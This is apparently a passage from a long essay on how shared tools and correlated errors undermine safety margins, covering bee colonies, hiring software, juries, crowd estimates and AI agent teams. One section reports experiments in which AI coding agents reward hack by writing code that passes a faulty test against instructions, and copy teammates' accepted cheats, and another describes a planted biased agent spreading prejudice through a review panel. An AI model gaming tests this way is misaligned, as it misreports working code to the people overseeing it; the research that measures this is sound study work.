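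Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues (2015), in *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency*, went beyond the natural average number of fathers, testing colonies with 15, 30 or 60. Colonies with 30 or 60 fathers raised more brood per bee than those with 15, and fewer of their samples contained parasitic *Varroa* mites. A later trial with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 fathers also found significant differences in mites and brood, but its results were incomplete when they appeared in the *Proceedings of the 2020 American Bee Research Conference*.

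The benefit is less consistent in working apiaries. A study of three commercial beekeeping businesses, summarised by North Carolina State University, found that queens had an effective average of 13.6 mates. This number did not differ between colonies that replaced their queen and those that kept her, but colonies whose queens had seven mates or fewer were nearly three times as likely to die during the study. The researchers did not assign the number of mates, so a weak queen could have both mated less and led a weaker colony. In *Neonicotinoid exposure increases Varroa destructor (Mesostigmata: Varroidae) mite parasitism severity*, diversity also did not reduce the extra mite damage linked to a common type of pesticide.

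The bee experiments are good evidence that differences between individuals can steady a group doing one job, but weaker evidence that differences between people do so, because natural selection has had a long time to adjust the hive. Delaplane and colleagues describe a queen's usual number of mates as a compromise between the dangers of mating flights and the benefits to the colony. Shared history seems to matter in grassland too. According to the 2014 review, native species that evolved together complement one another better than exotic species do. Nothing has adjusted the differences between traders or drivers in this way, so their thresholds could be too close together, too far apart or centred on the wrong value.

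## Hiring decisions made by the same software

Nobody planned the differences between recruiters either, but they help job applicants. One recruiter may turn down a good applicant for changing careers too often, and the next may not mind. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting the same good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. If all ten follow the same screening tool, that chance is 30%, because a single mistake by the tool leads to all ten rejections.

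*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, from a 2016 book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Employer after employer rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently detected signs of a mental health condition.

Human recruiters are not fully independent, though. Suppose one good applicant in ten has something on their CV, such as a long gap, that makes every recruiter 90% likely to reject them, while recruiters reject the other nine about 23% of the time. The average rejection rate is still about 30%, but now about 3.5% of good applicants are rejected by all ten employers. That is thousands of times the figure for independent recruiters and about an eighth of the figure for a shared tool. Variety therefore protects applicants less when recruiters more often make the same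 mistake about the same person.

### A better tool and worse hires

Sharing hiring software could also hurt employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when two firms use the same tool, the combined quality of the people they hire can fall, even if the tool is more accurate than either firm's own judgement.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own independent judgement or with a tool that gives both firms the same ranking. A randomly chosen firm goes first and hires its top-ranked candidate. The other firm then hires the highest remaining candidate on its own ranking.

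One version of the model uses a standard formula for imperfect rankings. The correct order is the most likely, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number, φ. A higher φ means more accurate rankings.

Take three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Let φ be 2 for each firm's own judgement and 2.15 for the tool. The firms then put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the tool does so 59.5% of the time. The formula gives these average values for the people hired:

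| Who uses the tool | First firm's hire | Second firm's hire | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 2.241 | 2.241 | 4.48 |
| Only the first firm | 2.272 | 2.230 | 4.50 |
| Both firms | 2.233 | 2.233 | 4.47 |

If the second firm relies on its own judgement, the first makes better hires with the tool than without it (2.272 against 2.241). It also does so if the second firm already uses the tool (2.233 against 2.230). The same is true for the second firm, so both adopt the tool, and both end up with slightly worse hires than if neither had (2.233 against 2.241).

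When two firms judge candidates separately, one can hire someone the other overlooked. If both use the same tool, they both miss the best candidate whenever it ranks that person last, which happens 12.9% of the time. If each uses its own less accurate judgement, both miss the best candidate only 11.6% of the time.

The loss in this example is under half a percent, and it depends on the tool being only slightly better than the firms. A tool that put the best candidate first 61% of the time would improve the combined hires even if both firms used it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, the combined value falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some other assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing a tool makes no difference or helps.

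Later theory points the same way. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much value a hiring market can lose when firms choose their tools selfishly, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of this kind. A model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg is less reassuring. When many firms make independent errors of equal size, together they hire almost only the best candidates, whereas firms that share a tool keep making its errors. However, firms in that model can't switch to a better tool if one appears.

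Even a small loss fits the idea of a hidden safety margin. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the loss can occur without a sudden shock, so it could persist for years unnoticed.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Outsiders rarely see what happens to one applicant at several employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* using records from pymetrics, which sells screening software. The records cover 3.4 million applicants, who sent 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

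Applicants play 12 or 16 online games, which aim to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of randomly chosen people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average it turns down 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because a position attracts about 2,400 applications and few employers would read the ones the software turned down.

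An applicant's outcomes at different employers can be correlated for two reasons. Some employers share a model, and 42 models served more than one company, although few applicants were scored by the same model twice. More often, different models score the same game results, because pymetrics reuses them for 330 days. A bad result therefore counts in every pymetrics application the person makes in that time.

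To compare repeated rejection with chance, the researchers grouped people by how many positions they had applied to. If Ana applied to firms X, Y and Z, the chance figure is the probability that all three firms would reject if each judged a different random applicant at its usual rejection rate. If people in Ana's group are rejected everywhere they applied more often than chance predicts, one person's rejections are linked.

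The decisions were linked at every number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. For a rough comparison, if every position rejected half its applicants independently, the figures would be 6% and 0.1%. But 84% of applicants applied only once, and only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

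The researchers also asked pymetrics to score 939 randomly chosen applicants on 495 of its models, as if they had applied everywhere. Each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the researchers also limited each person to models that had judged people with overlapping applications. A person then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

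### Fair on average, unfair by position

As a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, US regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the gap is statistically significant. Across all of pymetrics' positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio is 0.9, so the company passes.

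Bommasani and colleagues argue that the rule applies to each job separately. A vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still have equal totals for men and women. They found that, position by position, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of the applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone through. Fewer than 1% of positions failed for Hispanic or white applicants.

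These figures are probably too low, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the analysis leaves out positions with fewer than 30 applicants known to belong to the group. The gaps appeared even though the games don't ask about race and pymetrics tries to remove such differences from its models.

The racial gaps are a serious finding, but they are weak evidence about monoculture because the vendor's models differed from one another. The average could look fair only because of those differences, and a Black applicant rejected by one of the worst models would have had better odds with most of the others.

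### What the comparison with chance leaves out

Applicants also differ in how well they suit the jobs they apply for, so careful recruiters working independently would repeatedly reject the same weak applicants. Suppose employers share no software and decide independently, but half of all applicants face a 30% chance of rejection each time and the other half face 70%. After four applications, 12% of people would have been rejected every time, compared with 6% if everyone faced the average 50% chance. After ten applications, the figures would be 1.4% and 0.1%.

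Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. As a second comparison, they analysed a *correspondence study*, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies and record which ones get a reply. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 such applications to 108 large US employers between 2019 and 2021. Repeated rejection in that study was no more common than expected by chance. Among fictitious people with four applications, 28.9% got no reply, compared with the 33.3% expected.

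The economists' experiment is weak evidence that ordinary hiring gives people independent chances and that the shared vendor took them away. The economists made the fictitious applicants equally appealing, which removes the differences in quality that would produce repeated rejections anywhere. Applications were also matched loosely, with two counted as the same person if they shared a name and certain other traits, such as age group and club memberships. According to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which describes the experiment, each fictitious applicant got a randomly assigned work history, so one "person" may have had several careers. Some employers probably used screening software as well.

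The pymetrics data show that one person's results are linked across positions, but they can't show how much of that link would disappear if human recruiters made the decisions. No study yet seems to have had both recruiters and the software assess the same real applicants.

### Prejudices that recruiters share

The main objection to treating human recruiters as a safety margin is that they make some of the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. If every recruiter does this, applying to more employers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

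In a 2004 correspondence study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan applied to 1,112 job openings in Boston and Chicago. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reports that the callback rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black-sounding names than for those with white-sounding names. Kline and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 points across the large employers they studied. The prejudice is therefore common enough to affect average callback rates.

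However, the gap in the Kline study varied widely from firm to firm, as Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) stress in *Monocultural Biases*. This matters to applicants because they can get past a prejudiced employer by applying to a fairer one.

As a rough calculation, if employers call back 25% of white applicants and 22.9% of Black applicants, and otherwise decide independently, 5.6% of white applicants and 7.4% of Black applicants will hear nothing after ten applications. This shared prejudice raises the risk of hearing nothing by about a third, which is unjust, but ten applications still give a much better chance of a callback than one.

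These studies test only what a written application shows, so they miss prejudices about looks and accents that appear at interview. They also miss imitation between employers. Research that Bommasani and colleagues cite finds that long unemployment makes future interviews less likely. An employer who takes a long gap as a sign that others have rejected the applicant is copying those others, even if no software connects them. So an applicant judged by human recruiters probably gets more than one independent chance, but fewer than the number of applications they send. Nobody has measured how many, for recruiters or for human traders.

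### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could avoid sharing one tool by buying from different vendors, but with LLMs this brings less variety than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third by chance, since each question had three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

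Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, had more correlated errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different basic designs, much like the simulated traders that Ross and colleagues tested.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 LLMs got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. The paper traced these cases to flaws in the test. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed leaderboard data, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

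Their second experiment qualifies the encouraging result. The analysis has no outside measure of difficulty, so it infers that a question is hard when many models get it wrong. When they ran it on OpenAI's models alone, even those seemed to err independently, because a weakness they all shared made the questions look hard. The similarity became visible only after the researchers added models from other companies.

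Kim and colleagues had 20 LLMs rate résumés, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used the same LLM, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If the firms chose applicants at random, 0.3% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Using varied models therefore prevented most of these exclusions, but still left out far more people than independent decisions would have. Part of that 20% is reasonable, since some of the résumés were a poor match for the job.

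To separate good reasons for agreement from bad ones, Bone and colleagues asked LLMs from ten providers to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. An applicant counted as shut out if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference were random, about 1% of applicants would be shut out. The *base* versions, trained only to continue text, shut out 5.6%, and the finished versions, trained further to be useful assistants, shut out 17.3%.

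Most of that rise came from the finished models weighing skills and qualifications more consistently, which employers want. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. The finished models shut out 20.1% of applicants over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. Having ten vendors gave older applicants little protection, because the vendors' models were mostly biased in the same direction.

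### The jobs still go to somebody

Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom also proved the 2021 result, doubt that shared tools shut more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose two firms with one opening each choose from the same three candidates. If they share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had turned down. One person is left without a job, as happens when the firms use different rankings. If nothing is known about how the tools rank people, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person either way.

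This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment. It also weakens the example of the ten employers, which assumes that each one rejects a good applicant without hiring the next best. The reply is less convincing for screening tools with a fixed pass mark, since an employer can leave a position open or search again. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that some searches could fail if all the firms pursue the same few people.

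It also leaves open whether the same person misses out every year. Hedden and Raghavan argue that any decent tool will change its ranking as people gain experience and qualifications. But that depends on the tool. With pymetrics, applicants have to wait most of a year before they can retake the games.

Variety also has drawbacks for applicants. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, the people hired got jobs they preferred more when all the firms used one LLM, because successful candidates received several offers and could choose. Varied decisions favoured people with time to apply widely. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared an LLM.

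### Pooling, lotteries and audits

The simplest remedy is still for employers to use different tools, but they would have to seek out tools that differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have many equally accurate models that make different predictions about individual people, but standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms write their own data for the final stage of training instead of relying on the same public datasets.

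Firms could also combine their tools. In a simulation by Hedden and Raghavan, firms hiring from 1,000 candidates did best when they all used the average of their separate estimates, slightly worse when each used its own, and clearly worse when all shared a single estimate. The pooled tool is also a monoculture, but it is more accurate because independent errors cancel in an average. Someone would first have to build and pay for all the separate tools, and the gain shrinks if their errors are correlated.

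A third proposal is to let chance decide some cases, as *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) recommends. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and it wrongly gives a good applicant a score of 0.45, just under the pass mark of 0.5. All ten will reject that person. If each employer instead gives applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.5 an independent one-in-five chance of an interview, the risk of being rejected by all ten falls to 11%.

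However, each interview awarded by lottery may displace somebody with a higher score, and the lottery does not help a good applicant whom the tool scores at 0.1. Hedden and Raghavan also question its fairness, because lotteries suit people with equal claims and job candidates differ in merit. They argue that if two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the first is closer to fair than tossing a coin. This is less of a problem for a lottery limited to borderline scores, where the tool can barely distinguish between the candidates.

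Chance can also help with the objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling. If a tool never selects a certain kind of person, the employer never finds out that the tool was wrong about them. In a study they cite of hiring data from a Fortune 500 company, an algorithm that gave extra points to candidates whose estimated quality was more uncertain chose a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that ranked people only by estimated quality.

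Whichever remedy employers choose, somebody has to check whether it works. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to test for discrimination in each position and to track how many employers depend on the same tools. New York City already requires audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers, which would hide the gaps Bommasani and colleagues found. An employer can't do the second check alone, because it knows whom it rejected but not whether every other employer did too.

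## People and AI agents who influence one another

Employers who buy the same hiring software make correlated decisions without seeing one another's choices. Committee members see one another's choices and can change their minds in response. This influence helps when someone knows something the others have missed, but it does harm when it removes disagreement that would have revealed a mistake.

### Juries and the evidence they share

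In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its individual members. If every juror has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and 98% of the time in a jury of 101. The larger jury does better because its share of correct votes is usually closer to 60%, and so rarely falls below half.

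The theorem implies that a big enough jury is almost never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this conclusion untenable, because jurors hear the same witnesses, share a language and sit in the same hot room. Suppose a convincing witness lies in one trial in five, and each juror then has only a 20% chance of being right. In the other trials the chance is 70%, so the average is still 60%.

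| Size of jury | Majority right, independent jurors | Majority right, witness lies in one trial in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

With 11 members, the two juries are almost equally accurate. With 101, the independent jury is almost always right, while the other jury's accuracy levels off at 80%, the share of trials with honest witnesses. This ceiling is the equivalent, for votes, of the variance floor. In trials with a lying witness, the second jury with 101 members does worse than a single juror, who would be right one time in five.

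Secret ballots stop jurors from influencing one another, but they don't make the jurors' mistakes independent, because all the jurors heard the same testimony, including any lies. Copies of one AI model don't make independent mistakes either, even if they never exchange a message.

### When people see one another's answers

Discussion can make a group more certain without making its average estimate more accurate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150, which average 110. After comparing notes, they settle on 105, 110 and 115. Two of the three are now closer to the right answer, but the average is still 110. Anyone judging by the spread of guesses would at first have rightly placed the answer between 80 and 150, but would now wrongly place it between 105 and 115.

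A group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. In the example, that is 967 − 867 = 100 before the discussion and 117 − 17 = 100 after it. The average squared error and the variance both fell by 850, so the group's squared error did not change.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. The students answered each question five times. They earned money for getting close to the truth, with no reward for agreeing. On two questions they worked alone, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everybody's answers.

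When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. A minister who asked such a group for advice would hear nearly the same answer from everyone and could not tell that the agreement came from copying.

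Seeing other people's guesses did harm mostly by narrowing the range of guesses and making people more confident. The group's error fell slightly, mainly when people saw the average. Crowds whose members guessed independently were not especially accurate. Their average first guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184, because a few people guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which limits the effect of huge guesses (for 10, 100 and 1,000 it is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 370). By that measure, the crowd guessed too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%, a shared bias that keeping people apart cannot remove.

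Other experiments found that influence helps. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked participants to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. They reported that influence reliably improves a group's accuracy in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anybody else. *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, Northwestern University's short summary of the study, reports that accuracy suffered in centralised networks.

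A network where everyone has equal influence can become more accurate if the people who know more are also slower to change their minds. If the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 160 and 160, the average is 140. If the well-informed person doesn't move and the other two move halfway to the average, the guesses become 100, 150 and 150, and the average falls to about 133. Disagreement helps here because the people who were wrong notice it and revise their guesses.

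Individuals often become more accurate even if their group doesn't. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions, saw the others' answers and guessed again. Their typical error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 points out of 100 over three rounds. This doesn't contradict the Zurich result, because the three people in the first example also improved on average while their group's accuracy stayed the same.

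Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile the conflicting findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups whose members had equal influence were more accurate when the first guesses were spread fairly symmetrically, while groups in which one person carried more weight did better when a few people had guessed far too high.

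For example, suppose nine people guess 90 and one guesses 2,000, and the truth is 100. The plain average is 281. If one person chosen at random gets a third of the weight and the plain average gets the rest, then nine times out of ten that person guessed 90 and the result is 217, which is closer to the truth. One time in ten, that person guessed 2,000 and the result is 854.

Almaatouq and colleagues' theory is based on how often the group with a leader comes closer, and they acknowledge that another measure could change the result. Someone who cares about rare disasters would want to know about the 854. A group that follows one member can do better in most years and much worse in a few, and the same pattern is a concern when a whole company follows one AI assistant.

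### One assistant for everybody

An assistant that everyone consults is like a very influential member of the group. In an early experiment published in 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from an LLM made people's short stories more creative but also more alike. The meta-analysis that Hatmi cites in the essay on AI and productivity is consistent with this result.

Hatmi also describes a 2025 study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch in which people invented a toy. Nine participants who used ChatGPT named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Only 6% of the ideas in the ChatGPT group were unique, while everyone who worked without it came up with a unique idea.

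People can't easily get the variety back by asking an LLM again. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites work indicating that making an LLM's output more random does not produce meaningful diversity, and that models from different companies resemble one another. The evidence is less clear for factual questions, where most of the excess agreement between models disappeared when Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for hard questions.

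Whether sameness is harmful depends on the task. A toy company looking for one excellent idea gains little from a hundred versions of the same castle, but there is nothing wrong with everybody agreeing on a question that has a right answer. Studies of reasoning therefore bear more directly on safety than studies of creativity.

Hatmi summarises an experiment with 1,372 people that Shaw and Nave published in 2026. Participants followed the AI's advice about 80% of the time even when it was wrong. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14. Their confidence rose either way, as it did among the Zurich students.

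On those figures, an assistant improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time, since 25 × 0.36 is roughly 14 × 0.64. Almost any usable assistant is right more often than that, so a company that measures only averages would see no problem. But if 200 employees ask the same question and the assistant is wrong, about 160 of them will make the same mistake. If they had worked alone, some would also have been wrong, but probably in different ways.

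Average performance can fall as well. In a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, also cited by Hatmi, AI improved the quality of work by 40% on tasks that suited it and lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task that didn't.

Hatmi combines such findings in a simulation of a company with 200 employees. When they adopt AI without any safeguards, average errors fall by 38% but the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. No company has recorded these results, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the AI becomes less reliable in the same quarters in which a shock hits the company (8% of all quarters). That could happen, since AI systems have the least information to work from during unusual events, but the simulation can't show that it does. Hatmi describes the result as a stress test and admits that the model treats all conformity as harmful, despite the evidence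 from decentralised groups.

The simulation suggests remedies worth testing. Spreading the work over several AI vendors cut the worst losses by about 15%. Requiring employees to write down their own judgement before consulting the AI cut them by more, but slowed the work somewhat. Firms could also deliberately vary how people think. Hatmi cites a 2020 experiment by Keck and Tang in which groups that mixed intuitive and analytical judgements had nearly uncorrelated errors, while groups that used a single approach had strongly correlated errors.

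### A cheat that spreads through a team

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when one of them cheats by reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

The agents had to write short programs, each with a set of visible tests, one of which was faulty. For example, a test might expect a calculator to answer 5 when asked for 2 + 2. A correct program fails this test, but an agent can cheat by writing one that returns 5 for that input only. The instructions forbade such tricks and required agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish the task properly.

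Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments (with the methods and predictions fixed beforehand) on six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Teams shared a record of the code each member had submitted, and code that had passed the visible tests was normally marked as accepted.

| What a gpt-5.6-luna agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
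| Nothing, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

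The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences are convincing because Vaid changed one thing at a time. An agent that saw the cheat learned that somebody had got away with it, and also saw code that worked when every honest solution had failed. Both seem to have mattered, since changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, but when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, a third of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

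Disagreement helped most when it came early. When a cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule sharply reduced cheating. In another experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. When agents also saw one warning, 12 of 80 cheated, and when they saw two, 2 of 80 did. Once the system had accepted the cheat, most agents ignored the warning. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before work is accepted.

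Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

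However, the networks worked on two programming problems, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The evidence that cheating spreads through a large network therefore comes from one problem, and it isn't clear what made that problem different. Cheating also did not always carry over to a new agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of agents that had seen an empty record), but a fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated in 39% of cases.

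Most of these agents were copies of one model, so they had little behavioural diversity to lose. When they worked alone, 93% were honest, and the difference between honest and dishonest copies was due to chance, the machine equivalent of within-person variability. Separation protected the work, much as it protected human drivers in the San Francisco blackout. Once a shared record removed that separation, the honest majority gave far less protection than resistant plants give in a mixed field, because honest agents could start cheating.

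Mixing different models might have helped. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while OpenAI's gpt-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when it saw no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it saw one. But Vaid tested each model only with copies of itself, so we don't know whether a few Claude agents would have made the others cheat less. Resistance also varies among one company's models. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

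The experiments had no human teams for comparison. Vaid cites research in which people broke rules more readily after seeing others do so, so human programmers might also have copied an accepted cheat. Without knowing how many would have done so, we can't say whether replacing them removes a safety margin.

### Panels that talk themselves into agreement

A team can lose its disagreements without anyone cheating. Ganesh and colleagues set up panels of AI agents that scored a piece of work, read a summary of one another's comments and scored it again, for five rounds. The agents in a panel normally ran on the same LLM but had different roles, such as reviewing a program for security or for readability.

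They measured three tendencies:

- *conformity*, when the variance of the panel's scores shrinks from one round to the next,
- *polarisation*, when the panel's average moves towards an end of the scale, and
- *inertia*, when the average changes less in each round than in the one before.

If three reviewers first rate a program 2, 3 and 5 out of 5, and then 4, 4 and 5, the variance of their scores falls from 1.6 to 0.2 and the average rises from 3.3 to 4.3. The reviewer who first gave it a 2 may have been the only one to spot a security hole.

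Ganesh and colleagues found conformity, inertia and, more weakly, polarisation in all three tasks they tried. In most settings the variance of the scores fell by about half or more. These measures alone don't show harm, because a panel that reached the right answer through discussion would also converge and then stop changing its answers. The case for harm depends on what happened in each task.

The evidence is best for computer code, because a separate program could check the result for known security flaws. Panels of agents that criticised one another cut the overall rate of flaws by up to half. But among programs that the reviewers considered ready to use, certain flaws became more common over the rounds, and many of them were the same whichever LLM the panel used. A company that adopted such a panel would have fewer flaws in its software, but they would be more likely to match those in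 other companies' software, which would make them more useful to an attacker.

In the hiring task, the panels judged 8,000 résumés, made from 200 originals by changing the signs of gender and ethnicity. The researchers secretly instructed one agent to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds, then withdrew the instruction. By then the other agents had picked up the bias, and it persisted. Removing a prejudiced member from such a panel would therefore not remove the bias if the panel carried on from the same discussion.

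The evidence from scientific peer review is weaker. Panels of LLMs scored 1,950 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and the gap between the best- and worst-rated research areas widened with each round of discussion. The same areas scored lower whichever LLM did the reviewing. But some areas may have had weaker papers that year, and longer discussion might reveal that.

Ganesh and colleagues tried two remedies. Running the same panel ten times with different random choices changed the individual scores but not the overall pattern. When they mixed LLMs from different developers within a panel, the panels still passed on the planted bias and multiplied certain code flaws. The experiments cover only panels that discuss their work in rounds, so mixing models may still help when each one judges alone. It may be better to record every score before the agents read each other's,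 which would preserve the reviewer's 2.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends checking AI panels with other kinds of methods, such as human review or fixed rules, and treating unanimous agreement on unfamiliar problems as a warning sign. The code experiment supports this advice, because a rule-based program found what the panels had missed. But a warning triggered by every unanimous decision would mostly interrupt correct ones, so responding to it would have to take little effort.

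### A cautious group that was all alike

Agents can affect one another without communicating if they draw on the same limited supply. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, agents decided in each round whether to ask for one unit of something like electricity or computing power. The runs with uniform groups had three agents and only one unit, so the system was overloaded whenever two or more asked. If each agent asked at random a third of the time, they would overload it in 26% of rounds.

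The researchers gave all three agents in a group the same character. The cautious group overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, a rate that could not be distinguished from that of the random agents at this sample size. Groups told to do the opposite of the crowd reached 70%, groups told to trust recent patterns 81%, and optimists 89%. The safest and most dangerous groups tested were therefore both uniform, and they differed in the character their agents shared.

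Correlation isn't needed to explain the gap, because three independent agents that each asked 79% of the time would also overload the system in about 89% of rounds. The optimists shared a bias towards asking, and a group whose members ask too often will fail even if they decide independently. Varying their characters would help only as far as it made them ask less. An overload rate for mixed groups of the same size could test this, but the study doesn't report one.

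Caution also left agents with nothing for long periods. Across all the study's runs, more than half of the agents with the cautious character were of a type that asked in only a fifth of rounds. For agents of this type, the longest stretch without getting anything averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. If each agent ran a factory, this behaviour would protect the grid but shut the factory.

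The scoring may also have encouraged overloads. An agent earned a point for asking when there was room and for staying away when there wasn't, so it was rewarded for guessing what the others would do, not for protecting the system. If every agent asked half the time, which gives the highest total score that independent agents with a common rule can reach, the system would overload in 50% of rounds. But three of the four groups did much worse than that, so incentives alone don't explain the overloads.

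### The case for many kinds of AI

If agents that think alike fail together, that is a reason to want many different ones. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (King's College London, 2026) describes a strong version of this idea from a team whose senior author is Hector Zenil. The team argues mathematically that nobody can guarantee the perfect *alignment* of a generally intelligent AI system, meaning that it does what people want, because it will inevitably behave in ways its makers did not predict. They propose an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals and values that compete, cooperate and restrain one another's extremes, instead of relying on one perfectly controlled system.

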